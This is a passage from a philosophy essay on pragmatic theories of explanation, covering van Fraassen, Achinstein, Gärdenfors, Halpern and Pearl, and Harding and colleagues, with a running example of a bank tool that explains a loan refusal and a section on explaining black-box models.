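Lloyd and Anderson (1993), in *Empiricism, Objectivity, and Explanation*, reply that van Fraassen had already limited R, a point they credit to Alan Richardson. In the chapter that presents the theory, van Fraassen writes that "no factor is explanatorily relevant unless it is scientifically relevant". Accepted science determines which factors are relevant, and the questioner's interests select from them. Since accepted science excludes astral influence, van Fraassen would reject the question about Kennedy, as Kitcher and Salmon do, so there is no need to ask how an astrological answer would score. Cani (2016), in *The Pragmatics of explanation*, also argues that Kitcher and Salmon misunderstand the role of context.

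This reply works for the astrology example but less well for the flagpole. In accepted science, one equation relates the height of a pole, the length of its shadow and the angle of the sun, and we can solve it for any of the three. To rule out the shadow as an explanation of the height, accepted science would also have to include the claim that the pole produces the shadow and not the reverse. If we treat that as a fact about causes, we have begun the objective account of relevance that Kitcher and Salmon asked for. Van Fraassen told them in conversation that he saw the need to separate genuine relevance relations from the rest, and that Aristotle's list of types of cause was a promising start.

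The reply also has a weakness, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. Scientists sometimes agree that a theory is true but disagree about whether it explains something. Telling them that a scientific explanation uses accepted science and a relevance relation that scientists accept does not help them. A defender of van Fraassen can answer that no better theory is available, but that is true only if the causal theories fail.

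Lloyd and Anderson also accept the consequence that relevance varies with what a community believes. On their view, someone with no scientific grounds for excluding astral influence ought not to reject the question about Kennedy. Hempel and Oppenheim, who required true premises, would have said that an astrological account never explained anything. Lloyd and Anderson respond that we can find out which relations are objective only by consulting our theories. That is a good point about how we find out, but it does not show that relevance itself depends on what we accept.

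### Letting context set only the contrast

James Woodward, a co-author of the encyclopedia's article, gives context a smaller role. He holds that people's interests determine what they want explained, including the contrast, but that whether an answer explains it is an objective matter. Choosing a contrast class only specifies more exactly what is to be explained.

Woodward's own theory connects explanation with information that people could use to manipulate and control things, which makes explanation practical without making it depend on anyone in particular. The three values Mary would have to reach are information of this kind because they describe changes that would alter the network's output, whether or not she knows what a credit inquiry is.

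Potochnik argues that fixing the contrast isn't enough, using the example of food-sharing among vampire bats. Bats that have fed well regurgitate blood for others in their group that have not. Suppose biologists ask why bats share food selectively rather than not at all. One explanation is that a bat that shares is likely to receive food when its own hunt fails, and so is less likely to starve. Another would describe how the trait passes between generations, through genes or learning. Potochnik holds that the two explanations share the same explanandum and contrast, and that for biologists interested in one, the other is a non-explanation.

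Woodward could reply that the biologists are asking two questions: why sharing was an advantage, and how bats acquire the habit. Van Fraassen would say that the questions have the same topic and contrast class but differ in R, the relevance relation. Either way, the biologists want different facts because their interests differ, but the bats' history determines what those facts are.

Potochnik also claims that an account combining both explanations would be worse for either group because it would misrepresent what depends on what. This stronger claim is less convincing, because a biologist can describe how bats inherit the habit without suggesting that its advantage depends on the details of inheritance.

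None of this distinguishes Mary from the mortgage broker. If both ask why the bank refused rather than approved them, and both want reasons from their credit files, the same page answers both questions. Van Fraassen does not require a questioner to understand a direct answer. His theory also does not cover Mary's question about how to avoid credit inquiries, because it is not a why-question. Potochnik observes that his theory is still mainly about which relations in the world are explanatory. Peter Achinstein, in *The Pragmatic Character of Explanation*, goes further, arguing that the theory is not genuinely pragmatic.

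### A theory of a black box

Van Fraassen's account of explanation is part of his wider philosophy of science, constructive empiricism. On this view, science aims at theories that are empirically adequate, meaning they fit everything observable. Scientists can accept such a theory without believing what it says about things nobody can observe. A theory's power to explain is a reason to use it, but not an additional reason to think it true.

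Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2026) apply this philosophy to AI in *Scientific Theory of a Black-Box*. They propose that whoever is responsible for a black-box model should maintain a "scientific theory" of it for as long as it is in use. The theory consists of a record of the black box's observed behaviour, a simpler model that people can follow, procedures for building and updating that model, and documentation. The simpler model must agree with the black box on every recorded observation, even where the black box is wrong. Müller and colleagues do not claim that it reveals how the black box reasons.

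They tested the idea on a neural network that sorts abalone, a kind of shellfish, into three classes from seven measurements. Their algorithm, CoBoT, builds rules that assign a class to every animal whose measurements fall within certain ranges. To keep the rules readable, CoBoT starts with at most three measurements per rule, which a feature-attribution method picks out as important to the network's decision. When a new observation conflicts with a rule, the algorithm revises the rules. Empirical adequacy takes priority over readability, so if two animals match on the chosen measurements but the network puts them in different classes, the algorithm allows longer rules and starts again.

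Müller and colleagues say that the record "is not itself an explanation". To get an explanation, a person sends a query through an interface, a separate procedure that selects and arranges information for that person's purpose and may add background they need. A fish farmer might ask what would have to change for the model to class a batch as ready to harvest, while an auditor might ask whether it treats different groups of abalone consistently. The framework keeps van Fraassen's idea that an explanation answers a particular request. But it treats interfaces as optional additions and leaves most of their design to others, who would have to work out which contrast a person has in mind and what sort of reason they want.

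## The view that explaining is an act meant to produce understanding

Van Fraassen's theory deals with questions and answers but largely leaves out the person who gives an answer. Peter Achinstein starts with that person, and in *The Nature of Explanation* (1983) he treats explaining as an illocutionary act in Austin's sense, like warning or promising, and defines an explanation in terms of that act. Achinstein's *Evidence, explanation, and realism* (2010) reprints several of his essays on the theory.

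### What the speaker intends

Achinstein uses Q for a direct question, such as "Why did Nero fiddle?", and q for its indirect form, "why Nero fiddled". On his account, a speaker explains q by uttering some words only if the speaker believes that the words express a correct answer to Q. The speaker must also intend the words to make q understandable by getting the audience to know that the words express a correct answer to Q.

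This last requirement rules out indirect ways of producing understanding. A history teacher who says "Read chapter four" may intend her pupils to understand why Nero fiddled, and she may succeed. But she has not explained it to them, because "Read chapter four" does not answer the question.

Achinstein treats understanding as a kind of knowledge. You understand why Nero fiddled if you know a particular proposition to be a correct answer to that question, and the proposition is what he calls "content-giving". In the example Salmon discusses, the proposition is that the reason Nero fiddled is that he was happy. Someone who feels enlightened by a false answer does not understand why Nero fiddled, and neither does someone who guesses the right answer without knowing that it is right.

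The word "content-giving" is meant to exclude empty answers. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Explanation* gives the example that Mr Pheeper died because he ceased to live. It also says that, for Achinstein, "186,000 miles per second" does not explain what the speed of light is, because the number is too large to mean anything to us. It would be more illuminating to say that light could go round the earth about seven and a half times in a second.

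The second example raises a difficulty for Achinstein. An astronomer can make good use of the figure of 186,000 miles per second, so whether it is empty seems to depend on who hears it. Yet according to Garzón Rodríguez's *Peter Achinstein y el carácter pragmático de la explicación*, Achinstein thinks we can define a content-giving proposition without mentioning explainers or audiences. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy criticizes the notion as too vague, and the speed-of-light example seems to support that criticism.

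Unlike van Fraassen, who limits explanations to answers to why-questions, Achinstein also includes explanations of what something is, or how, when or where it happened. The speaker does not have to spell out the whole answer. If a colleague asks why you are late, you can say "The trains", provided that this is enough for that colleague to grasp the complete answer.

### The act and its product

The word "explanation" can refer to an act of explaining or to what the act produces. Achinstein takes the act to be more basic, because the words alone do not determine what a speaker has produced. Suppose John feels ill one morning and a physician says, "He drank too much last night." The physician has explained why John feels ill. John's wife might use the same words to criticise him, in which case, as Salmon reports the theory, she has not produced an explanation. A friend might use them to excuse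 John's rudeness at a party.

Achinstein therefore defines an explanation as an ordered pair of a proposition, which answers a question, and a type of act. In the usual explanation of the tides, the proposition is that tides occur because of the moon's gravitational pull, and the type of act is explaining why tides occur. When John's wife criticises him, she expresses the same proposition as the physician but performs a different type of act.

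The friend's excuse is a less clear case. It works only if the host accepts that drink was the reason for John's rudeness, so the friend seems to be explaining and excusing at the same time. This is consistent with the theory, since a speaker can have two intentions at once. But it means that a remark may be an excuse or a criticism and still be an explanation.

Achinstein's pair contains a type of act rather than a particular performance, so an explanation can exist even if nobody ever gives it. He can therefore agree with Craver that some phenomena have explanations that nobody will discover. Potochnik also puts communication first but seems less willing to allow this, because she holds that facts must be represented and communicated before they bear the right relation to the people who want an explanation.

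### Correct explanations and good ones

For Achinstein, an explanation is correct if the proposition in the pair is true. A correct explanation may still be bad if the audience cannot follow it or it does not address what interests them. To judge whether an explanation is good, he introduces "instructions", which are rules about the kind of answer to give. One instruction might be to cite a law, as Hempel required. Another might be to give a cause, or to describe what happens at the microscopic level.

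Someone who asks why the lights have gone out usually wants to get them back on. The instruction implicit in the question is to give an answer that helps with that, so a lecture on Maxwell's equations, which govern electricity and magnetism, would be a poor reply even if every word were true. In general, Achinstein holds that instructions are appropriate for an audience if four conditions hold:

- The audience does not already understand the matter in the way the instructions call for.
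- Some answer that follows the instructions would enable the audience to understand it in that way.
- The audience is interested in understanding it in that way.
- Understanding it in that way would be valuable for the audience.

It is also enough if the explainer can reasonably believe all four conditions hold. An explainer with misleading evidence about the audience can therefore follow appropriate instructions and still not improve anyone's understanding.

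Achinstein uses episodes from the history of science to argue that no single set of instructions for explaining suits every scientific context. On his view, Hempel's demand that an explanation include a law is one instruction among many, and it suits only some audiences.

These conditions separate Mary from the mortgage broker, which van Fraassen's theory could not do. If the three values on the bank's page are accurate, the page gives both of them a correct answer to why the bank refused the loan. But an instruction to answer in the language of credit files suits only the broker, because Mary could not understand the refusal in those terms unless somebody also told her what a credit inquiry is. On this view, the bank's explanation is therefore good for the broker but not for Mary.

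In *The Pragmatic Character of Explanation*, Achinstein calls a sentence about explanation pragmatic if its truth conditions mention, explicitly or implicitly, an explainer or an audience. A pragmatic sentence is strongly pragmatic if its truth can change depending on who gives or receives the explanation, and weakly pragmatic otherwise. He argues that sentences of the form "E is a good explanation of q" are strongly pragmatic.

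His main example is Ernest Rutherford's 1911 account of why some alpha particles bounced back when physicists fired them at thin metal foil. Rutherford proposed that the atom's charge is concentrated in a tiny centre. Physicists needed his calculation of how many particles should scatter at each angle, because they could test it. A schoolchild who asks the same question today does not need the calculation, and would probably understand less if a teacher began with it.

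Garzón Rodríguez objects that the weakly pragmatic category serves no purpose. If changing the people involved never changes whether something is an explanation, then the reference to people adds nothing, and Hempel could accept it without giving anything up. This seems right about what counts as an explanation, but it doesn't apply to the claim about good explanations, since changing the audience does change whether an explanation is good. The disagreement with Hempel is then over whether a theory of scientific explanation should cover what makes explanations good, or only what makes them correct.

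### A baffled patient and an overheard remark

Because Achinstein defines explaining by what the speaker intends, a speaker can explain something to a listener who fails to understand it. For example, a consultant might tell a patient, sincerely and accurately, why she must change her medicine, but use terms she has never heard and leave her baffled. On Achinstein's account, he still explained it to her, because he believed his answer was correct and intended her to understand it.

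Ordinary English supports this verdict. People often complain, "I explained it twice and they still didn't understand," but "I convinced them twice and they still didn't believe me" is a contradiction. The patient can also give the consultant what Austin called uptake, since she can tell that he is explaining something even though she cannot follow the explanation.

Some experimental evidence counts against Achinstein's view. Wilkenfeld and Lombrozo (2018), in *Explanation classification depends on understanding*, found that people are more likely to classify what someone says as an explanation when it causes the recipient to understand. This does not refute Achinstein, because people may still count some statements that fail to produce understanding as explanations, and they may sometimes use "explanation" to mean a good one. Theories that define explanation partly by its effect on the hearer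 fit the finding more easily.

Suppose a visitor overhears John's wife criticising him for drinking too much. The visitor learns why John is ill, though John's wife did not mean to explain it. On Achinstein's account, nobody explained John's illness to the visitor, which sounds right. But the visitor still understands it, since he knows a correct answer to the question of why John is ill. People often learn why things happened from gossip, confessions and private diaries, even though the people who spoke or wrote them were not trying to explain anything to them. So whether somebody has explained something depends partly on the speaker's intention, but a hearer can come to understand without that intention.

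Sovrano and Vitali give another example of an answer that does not explain. If someone asks how you are doing, "I am fine" is only an answer. If you say you are fine because you were afraid you would test positive for COVID-19 and you didn't, Sovrano and Vitali think this is more like an explanation, because you intend the other person to understand how you are. But the longer reply also gives a reason, so the example does not show that the intention makes the difference.

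Examinations cause more trouble for the theory. A student who writes a good answer to "Explain why tides occur" has surely explained why they occur, even though she knows the examiner already understands this and she doesn't intend to teach him anything. Achinstein could say that she intends to make the tides understandable to anyone who did not already understand them. This reply is reasonable, but it replaces the actual audience with a hypothetical one.

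### Whether the explainer has to understand

More recent work concerns when it is proper to explain something, which is a separate question from what counts as explaining it. Someone may break the norms for explaining and still have explained something, just as a footballer who picks up the ball breaks a rule but is still playing football.

In *Understanding and the Norm of Explanation*, Turri proposes that an explanation should express understanding. His evidence comes largely from conversation. If somebody asks how a fire started, "Sorry, I don't understand it myself" is a good reason for not explaining. Someone who admits to not understanding the fire and then offers to explain it sounds inconsistent. And if somebody objects that you are in no position to explain the fire, you can answer by saying, truthfully, that you understand why it happened.

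Turri also argues from a rule that many philosophers accept, that people should assert only what they know. An explanation consists of assertions that answer questions such as "why?" and "how?", and to understand something is to know the answers to such questions. So people should explain only what they understand. This norm may be a strong tendency that allows exceptions, as Turri does not claim that it is strict.

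The philosopher Gaszczyk describes an apparent exception, adapted from a well-known case of Jennifer Lackey's. Stella teaches evolution at a university and knows the theory thoroughly, but she is a creationist and believes it is false. She teaches it accurately because she thinks that is her duty, and her students come to understand it. Gaszczyk concedes that Stella is insincere, and that she does not understand evolution herself, since she does not believe it happened. But she has explained it properly, so an explainer does not have to understand what they are explaining.

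Gaszczyk thinks that Achinstein could accept this case because Stella intends her students to understand. But Achinstein also requires a speaker to believe that the answer is correct. Stella does not believe this, so by his conditions she has not explained evolution. That is hard to accept, because her lectures might be word for word the same as those of a colleague who believes the theory. Achinstein could reply that she has explained only what the theory claims. But Stella does not present her statements as reports of a theory, and her students naturally take her to believe them.

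Gaszczyk also rejects the requirement that the answer be true. A primary-school teacher may tell pupils that electrons travel round the nucleus in circular orbits, as in Bohr's early model, while knowing that this is false. The pupils still gain some understanding of atoms, and a more accurate account would have confused them. Gaszczyk therefore proposes the norm that an explainer must put the audience in a position to understand. Under this norm, the understanding can be partial and can rest on falsehoods, provided that it is suitably grounded in the facts. The consultant who baffled his patient did explain her change of medicine, but he violated the norm in doing so.

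The atom example is less decisive than the Stella example, because Achinstein and Turri could say that the pupils understand only what is true in the model, such as that an atom has a small nucleus with electrons around it, and that the orbits are a picture that helps them learn this. Gaszczyk's norm also has to exclude false accounts that merely satisfy people. Gaszczyk rules out creationism because it does not answer to the facts, and would judge a false theory partly by whether it makes correct predictions and has practical uses, which depends on the world rather than the audience.

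### A tool that tells Mary why the bank refused her

The tool in Mary's case calculates three values and prints them. It has no beliefs about her application and does not intend her to understand anything, so on Achinstein's account it does not explain the refusal.

The bank may be explaining the refusal through the tool. People routinely explain things through leaflets and textbooks, and whoever designed the page presumably wanted customers to understand it. But perhaps nobody at the bank has looked at Mary's result, so nobody there has a belief about why the bank refused her in particular. The staff believe only that whatever the tool prints will be correct. This general belief may be enough for the bank to count as explaining the refusal. A railway company can use an automatic display to inform passengers that their train is late, even if no employee has noticed the delay.

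On Sovrano and Vitali's stricter reading of Achinstein, a system that fills in the blanks of a ready-made answer does not explain, because illocution is missing. But this would exclude too much. A hospital may use a standard letter, with a blank for the test result, to tell patients why they need a second test. The letter can explain this because somebody wrote it for that purpose.

Even if neither the tool nor the bank has explained anything, Mary may be able to learn from a correct answer on the page, just as the visitor could learn from overhearing John's wife. But Achinstein's definition of understanding requires her to know that the answer is correct. If she has good reason to distrust the bank, she may not gain that knowledge from a true statement on its page, however clearly it is written.

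Sovrano and Vitali find Achinstein's idea of intention too abstract to build into software, so they redefine illocution as answering basic questions that the user has not asked. This removes the need for a model of human intention. Gaszczyk's norm does not mention intention either, and a tool could put Mary in a position to understand. But a norm applies to someone we can criticise for breaking it, and if the page leaves Mary baffled, she will complain about the bank, not the program.

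### What makes an answer correct

The main objection to Achinstein is that he describes what people do when they explain but does not say what makes an explanation correct. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that he may be answering a different question from the one Hempel and his critics were asking. Salmon calls the theory "seriously question-begging". Achinstein says that we understand Nero's fiddling if we know that "The reason Nero fiddled is that he was happy" is a correct answer. This does not explain why Nero's happiness is the reason he fiddled, rather than some other fact, such as Caesar's assassination on the Ides of March. Hempel and Oppenheim were trying to state the conditions under which such an answer is correct.

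Achinstein anticipated this objection and tried to rebut it in the book, but Salmon was not convinced. A further reply can draw on Achinstein's argument that nobody can produce the kind of model of explanation Hempel wanted. He thinks people who look for such models make two demands. The first is that, when we explain a particular event, statements about particular facts should not by themselves entail that the event happened. That is why Hempel's derivations need laws. The second is that once we know the premises are true, we should be able to tell, without investigating the world further, whether they explain the event.

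Achinstein argues that a model cannot meet both demands. Suppose a man eats a pound of arsenic, and everyone who does so dies within a day. These premises entail that he dies within a day. But if a bus kills him before the poison can work, the premises do not explain his death, even though they are true, and we can discover this only by investigating how he died. We could exclude the case by adding a premise that the arsenic killed him within a day, but that premise states a particular fact and entails by itself that he died within a day, which the first demand forbids.

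If this argument is sound, the lack of a formal test of correctness is not a fault in Achinstein's theory. Salmon agrees that no formal model can provide such a test, even though he had spent years developing one. But he thinks correctness can still be explained. In his view, an adequate explanation identifies the mechanisms that brought the event about, and scientists have to discover those mechanisms. Achinstein's account of the act of explaining is compatible with this view. Whether happiness was the reason Nero fiddled would then depend on Nero, not on who asks about him.

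## The view that an explanation is what changes the explainee

Achinstein counts the consultant as having explained the change of medicine because he meant the patient to understand it, even though she followed none of it. Other theories hold that an explanation changes the person who receives it, for example by making a fact less surprising or helping them decide what to do. These theories disagree about which change matters and whether the actual hearer has to undergo it.

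### Making a fact less surprising

In *A Pragmatic Approach to Explanations*, Gärdenfors (1980) argued that we cannot tell whether some sentences explain a fact without knowing what the hearer believes. In his view, people ask for an explanation when they know something happened but did not expect it, and an explanation brings "cognitive relief" by making the event less surprising.

Van Fraassen's theory ran into a difficulty here, because someone who knows that an event happened already gives it a probability of 1. Gärdenfors's solution is to imagine the hearer giving up the belief that it happened while keeping as many other beliefs as possible. Chajewska and Halpern (2013), in *Defining Explanation in Probabilistic Systems*, set out the definition he built on this idea. Let E be the event, X the proposed explanation, and P<sup>−</sup> the hearer's probabilities after giving up the belief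 in E. X explains E to that hearer if two conditions hold:

- P<sup>−</sup>(E | X) > P<sup>−</sup>(E), which means that learning X would have made E more probable.
- The hearer does not already know X.

In one of Gärdenfors's examples, a Mr Johansson has lung cancer after working with asbestos for many years. A close friend knows about the job and needs to hear how often asbestos workers develop the disease. A doctor who has never met him knows the statistics and needs to hear about the job, and someone who knows neither needs to hear both.

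Harding and colleagues adapt another of his examples. Alice comes back from a work trip, and her friend Bob asks why she is so tanned. She says, "I was just in Rome!" To see how the definition works, suppose Bob thinks she could have got the tan only from the sun in Rome or from a tanning salon. Before he saw her, he thought there was a 10 per cent chance that she had been in Rome, an 80 per cent chance that it was sunny there, and a 5 per cent chance that she had visited a salon, each independent of the others. Another friend, Nadia, has the same beliefs except that she knows it rained in Rome all week.

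| | Bob | Nadia |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a tan, before Alice's answer | 12.6% | 5% |
| Probability of a tan, given that Alice was in Rome | 81% | 5% |

If Alice was in Rome, Bob would expect her to come back pale only if it was not sunny (20 per cent) and she also stayed away from tanning salons (95 per cent). The probability of both is 19 per cent, which leaves 81 per cent for a tan. Nadia thinks Rome is rainy, so for her the trip makes a tan no more likely. The same true answer, that Alice was in Rome, therefore explains the tan to Bob but not to Nadia. It also would not explain the tan to a third friend who already knew about the trip, though "It was sunny" might.

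Gärdenfors measured the power of an explanation by how much it raises the probability of the event being explained. Chajewska and Halpern prefer to divide the new probability by the old one. A rise from 0.500001 to 0.51 is the same size as a rise from 0.000001 to 0.01, but the first hardly matters, while the second makes the event ten thousand times as probable.

### What surprise leaves out

Faye (2019), in *The Pragmatic-Rhetorical Theory of Explanation*, objects that explanations do not make us more confident of what we already know. A gardener who finds her dahlias wilted overnight is certain that they have wilted before anyone mentions the frost. Faye is right, but Gärdenfors can accept this point because he sets that certainty aside before measuring her surprise.

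A bigger problem is that people want explanations of things that do not surprise them. A sailor with a tide table knows when the water will rise and may still wonder why it does. People can also stop being surprised without understanding much. Once Mary reads that her file fell short of three values the bank required, she will probably find the refusal unsurprising, even if she has no idea what a credit inquiry is. By Gärdenfors's definition, the bank's page would then explain the refusal to her as well as to the broker.

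Chajewska and Halpern show that the definition also lets in some very bad explanations. "Alice is tanned and this coin landed heads" makes it certain that Alice is tanned. If Bob has not seen the coin, he does not already know the whole statement, so it counts as an explanation and gets the highest possible score. Similarly, if a doctor tells Bob that David has a certain disease, a symptom David has counts as an explanation because it makes the disease more probable. Bob would not accept the symptom as the reason David is ill, although he would accept it as the reason the doctor thinks so. Gärdenfors was aware of such cases and called the symptom an explanation, but not a causal one. Chajewska and Halpern reply that all explanations are causal, and that the symptom explains only the doctor's belief.

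The man who takes birth control pills raises the same problem, because the pills meet both conditions for a listener who does not know that men cannot become pregnant.

### Adding causes

Halpern and Pearl (2008), in *Causes and Explanations*, agree with Gärdenfors that what explains something to one person may not explain it to another. But they replace his test of probability with a test of causation. They define causation using a causal model, which consists of variables and equations for how each variable depends on others. The equations have a direction, so changing the height of a flagpole in the model changes the length of its shadow, but changing the shadow does not change the pole.

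Halpern and Pearl define an explanation, roughly, as a fact that the hearer is not certain of but that, if true, would be an actual cause of the event, whatever else turns out to be true. An actual cause is something that contributed to the event on that particular occasion. The explanation must also contain nothing superfluous. Suppose two arsonists each drop a match in a dry forest. If one match was enough to burn the forest down, naming either arsonist explains the fire. If it took both matches, the explanation has to name both arsonists, because naming only one would make people ask who the accomplice was.

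Harding and colleagues argue that these conditions exclude good explanations. For all Bob knows, it rained in Rome and Alice got her tan at a salon. In that case, being in Rome would not have caused the tan, so "I was just in Rome" does not meet the conditions. Halpern and Pearl would call it a partial explanation, which Alice could complete by adding that it was sunny. But Bob can infer that it was sunny, because otherwise being in Rome would not explain her tan.

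The requirement that an explanation tell people something new also has a problem. Suppose a house burned down because its roof was thatched. A neighbour may know that the roof was thatched but not that thatch is a fire risk. "Because the roof was thatched" is then a good answer, even though the neighbour already knew that fact.

### Explaining as helping someone decide

Harding and colleagues keep only the requirement that the answer cite an actual cause. They try to derive whatever was right in the other conditions from a model of how people talk to each other. The model builds on a mathematical version of Grice's norms of conversation, which linguists and psychologists call the rational speech act framework.

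The model starts with the situations that the listener considers possible. Each situation, w, combines a causal model with the facts of the case. For Alice's tan, the causal model's one rule is that she is tanned if she went to a salon, or if she was in Rome and it was sunny. Bob knows the rule and can see the tan, so he considers five situations possible.

The next part is a "literal listener", who takes a message m at face value. This listener rules out every situation in which m is false and keeps the relative probabilities of the rest:

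P<sub>literal</sub>(w | m) ∝ Prior(w) × (1 if m is true in w, otherwise 0)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". With the probabilities I gave Bob above replaced by his updated ones after seeing the tan, the calculation looks like this:

| In Rome | Sunny there | Went to a salon | Probability once Bob sees the tan | Probability after "because I was in Rome" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | 60.3% | 95% |
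| No | Yes | Yes | 28.6% | 0 |
| No | No | Yes | 7.1% | 0 |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 3.2% | 5% |
| Yes | No | Yes | 0.8% | 0 |

Bob now knows that it was sunny, though Alice never mentioned the weather. Nadia, however, is certain that it rained, so in every situation she considers possible, Alice's answer is false. She has to doubt either Alice or the weather report.

So far the model covers only what a listener learns. Harding and colleagues also give the listener a decision to make, with a reward R(a, w) for taking action a in situation w. In one of their examples, Bob arrives late to meet Alice and Charlie and finds Charlie cross with him. Bob knows that his lateness is one cause. He also forgot Charlie's birthday the week before, and thinks it as likely as not that this is another cause. He asks Alice why Charlie is cross, because he has to decide what to apologise for and would rather not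 bring up the birthday unnecessarily.

| | Charlie minds only the lateness | Charlie minds both |
|---|---|---|
| Bob apologises for being late | 1 | −1 |
| Bob apologises for both | −1 | 1 |

The listener tends to choose the action with the highest expected reward. A number β<sub>L</sub> controls how reliably he does so:

π<sub>literal</sub>(a | m) ∝ exp(β<sub>L</sub> × expected reward of a after hearing m)

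Here π is the probability of choosing an action. When β<sub>L</sub> is zero, the listener chooses at random, and as β<sub>L</sub> grows, the listener gets closer to always choosing the best option.

The speaker knows the true situation and works out how a literal listener would act on each message. U(m, w) is the average reward the listener would then receive. She subtracts the cost of the message, which covers the effort of producing it and of understanding it, and tends to choose the message with the best result:

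P<sub>speaker</sub>(m | w) ∝ exp(β<sub>S</sub> × [U(m, w) − Cost(m)])

Suppose Alice can say either "because you were late" or "because you forgot his birthday", that the two answers take equal effort, and that she and Bob always choose the best option. The first answer is true in both situations, so a literal listener would still not know what to do and would average zero. The second is true only if Charlie minds both, so a literal listener would apologise for both. If Charlie minds both, Alice should mention the birthday, which earns 1. If he minds only the lateness, she should mention that, because mentioning the birthday would earn −1.

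The real Bob is a "pragmatic listener", who takes into account how Alice chooses her words:

P<sub>pragmatic</sub>(w | m) ∝ Prior(w) × P<sub>speaker</sub>(m | w)

When she says "because you were late", he infers that the birthday is not the problem, since she would have mentioned it if it were. He apologises only for being late.

Harding and colleagues define the goodness of an explanation as the listener's average reward after hearing it, minus what he would have averaged without it:

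Goodness(m, w) = Σ<sub>a</sub> π<sub>pragmatic</sub>(a | m) R(a, w) − Σ<sub>a</sub> π<sub>prior</sub>(a) R(a, w)

With Alice's answer, Bob gets 1 instead of the zero he would have averaged by guessing, so the answer's goodness is 1. Yet she only cited something he already knew to be a cause.

Often a speaker does not know what decision the listener faces. Harding and colleagues then have her imagine that he is playing a "manipulation game", in which he picks one variable and scores if changing it would change the outcome. In the house fire example, suppose that 10 per cent of houses have thatched roofs and that there is a drought 60 per cent of the time. If a fire needs both, changing the roof makes a difference 60 per cent of the time, whenever there is a drought, while changing the weather makes a difference only 10 per cent of the time. The speaker should therefore cite the roof. If either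 is enough to start a fire, changing the roof makes a difference 40 per cent of the time and changing the weather 90 per cent, so she should cite the drought. This fits experiments in which people prefer to cite the unusual cause when an event needed both causes, and the usual one when either was enough.

### Why short explanations are often better

Philosophers often consider brevity a virtue of explanations. Halpern and Pearl include it in their definition, while Harding and colleagues derive it from the effort of speaking.

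Suppose Bob finds that someone has drunk his milk. Either or both of his roommates, Charlie and Dana, could have done it, and he thinks the three possibilities are equally likely. He wants to confront whoever did it. Confronting the sole culprit earns 1, and confronting only an innocent roommate earns −1. Confronting both earns 1 if both are guilty and 0 otherwise, and confronting only one of two culprits earns 0.

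In fact, both of them drank it. If Alice says "Charlie drank it", a literal listener cannot tell whether Dana did too, so confronting Charlie alone and confronting both look equally good, and he averages half a point. If she names both, he gets a full point. Alice should therefore give the longer answer unless the penalty for the extra words is more than half a point. If Bob cared only whether Charlie was guilty, mentioning Dana would gain him nothing, and the shorter answer would be better with any penalty at all.

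In the same example, Bob would have confronted both roommates even if Alice had said nothing, because the rewards made that his best option. Naming both culprits therefore has a goodness of zero, even though it tells Bob exactly who drank his milk. The measure is based only on how much an explanation improves the explainee's decision.

Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard acknowledge in *Toward a Formal Pragmatics of Explanation*, a shorter presentation of the theory, that scientists ask why-questions without ever facing a concrete decision that depends on the answer, and that extending the theory to such cases will take more philosophical work. The theory suits instructions better. *Effective Explanations Support Planning Under Uncertainty* (2026) applies it to explanations of how to do something, which succeed if they help the listener act.

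Harding and colleagues treat explanation as more than communication. Telling someone that you walked in the park is usually just a description, but it becomes an explanation if they have asked why your shoes are muddy. On this account, the difference is that the answer conveys information about causes.

They also side with Lewis against van Fraassen about the fatal road accident. They think the physician, the barrister and the others all describe parts of one causal model, and that each chooses the part that helps a particular audience decide something. If the physician had witnessed the accident and a court asked her whether the driver was distracted, describing the victim's haemorrhage would not help.

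### Mental models, understanding and rhetoric

Other theories in this family are less formal. In *Induction* (1986), John Holland and three colleagues describe people as predicting events with mental models made of rules. When a prediction fails, people look for new rules that would repair the model, and explaining the failure is part of this repair. Like Gärdenfors, Holland and his colleagues start from a failed expectation. But in their account, the repair changes what a person will predict in future as well as how surprising one past event seems, and a person can make it alone.

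In *Functional Explaining*, Wilkenfeld proposes that explanations are whatever produces understanding in the right circumstances and in the right way. Requiring the right way would presumably exclude a blow to the head that happened to leave someone understanding the tides. Requiring only the right circumstances means that an explanation can fail with a particular hearer and still be an explanation. The bank's page could therefore be an explanation even though it baffles Mary, because it would produce understanding in someone who knows about credit files. But a good deal depends on which circumstances are right. With enough training, somebody might come to understand the refusal from a printout of the network's weights, and if such training counted among the right circumstances, the printout could be an explanation too.

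Potochnik is more concerned with the interests a group of researchers share than with what happens in one person's mind. She holds that an explanation must stand in the right relation to both the world and its audience, and that the audience comes first, because researchers' interests determine which facts an explanation should include and in how much detail. In her vampire bat example, biologists who study why sharing food benefits bats assume that the habit can be inherited, while those who study how it spreads may reduce all its advantages and disadvantages to a single number. Potochnik predicts that scientists with different interests will go on producing separate explanations of the same thing, but she insists that the facts do not change with anyone's interests. She requires only that an explanation be able to produce understanding.

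Faye treats explanation as a kind of rhetoric and borrows Lloyd Bitzer's account of the rhetorical situation. Such a situation contains a problem that words can help solve, an audience that the speaker can influence, and constraints on what the speaker can usefully say. For an explanation, the problem is a gap in the questioner's knowledge, and the constraints include the facts and the questioner's beliefs and interests. A toxicologist may tell a jury only that strychnine killed the victim, but tell other toxicologists how its molecules acted on the body's cells.

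Faye also separates being an explanation from succeeding as one. An answer is an explanation if it is relevant to the question. It has "explanatory force" only if it persuades the audience that it is correct, which depends partly on whether they trust the speaker. For example, Faye counts visitors from outer space as a relevant, though very improbable, explanation of patterns in English cornfields, because such visitors could have made them. The height of the Eiffel Tower is not relevant, because it could not have made the patterns.

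### False explanations that work

All of these theories must account for the fact that a falsehood can change people too. In Faye's example, a man comes home with lipstick on his collar and falsely tells his wife that his bus stopped suddenly and a woman's face bumped into his shoulder. His wife does not believe him. Faye still counts the lie as an explanation because it is relevant, but says it has no force. It would have had force too if the wife had believed it.

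The lie would also meet Gärdenfors's conditions, because the wife would find the lipstick much less surprising if she believed it. It could repair her mental model in Holland's sense too, at least until she found contrary evidence, such as a love letter.

Harding and colleagues define "because" so that the husband's statement is false, but their formula for the speaker does not require her to tell the truth. When Charlie minds only Bob's lateness, Alice avoids blaming the birthday because that would lead Bob to make the wrong apology, not because it would be untrue. A speaker in the model could therefore choose a useful lie. Suppose a child asks why her tooth hurts. The true answer is that bacteria turn sugar into acid, which dissolves the tooth. A false answer that is easier to explain is that tiny worms eat the sugar and bore into her teeth. If both answers would get her to brush, they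 have equal goodness, so the speaker in the model will prefer the easier one.

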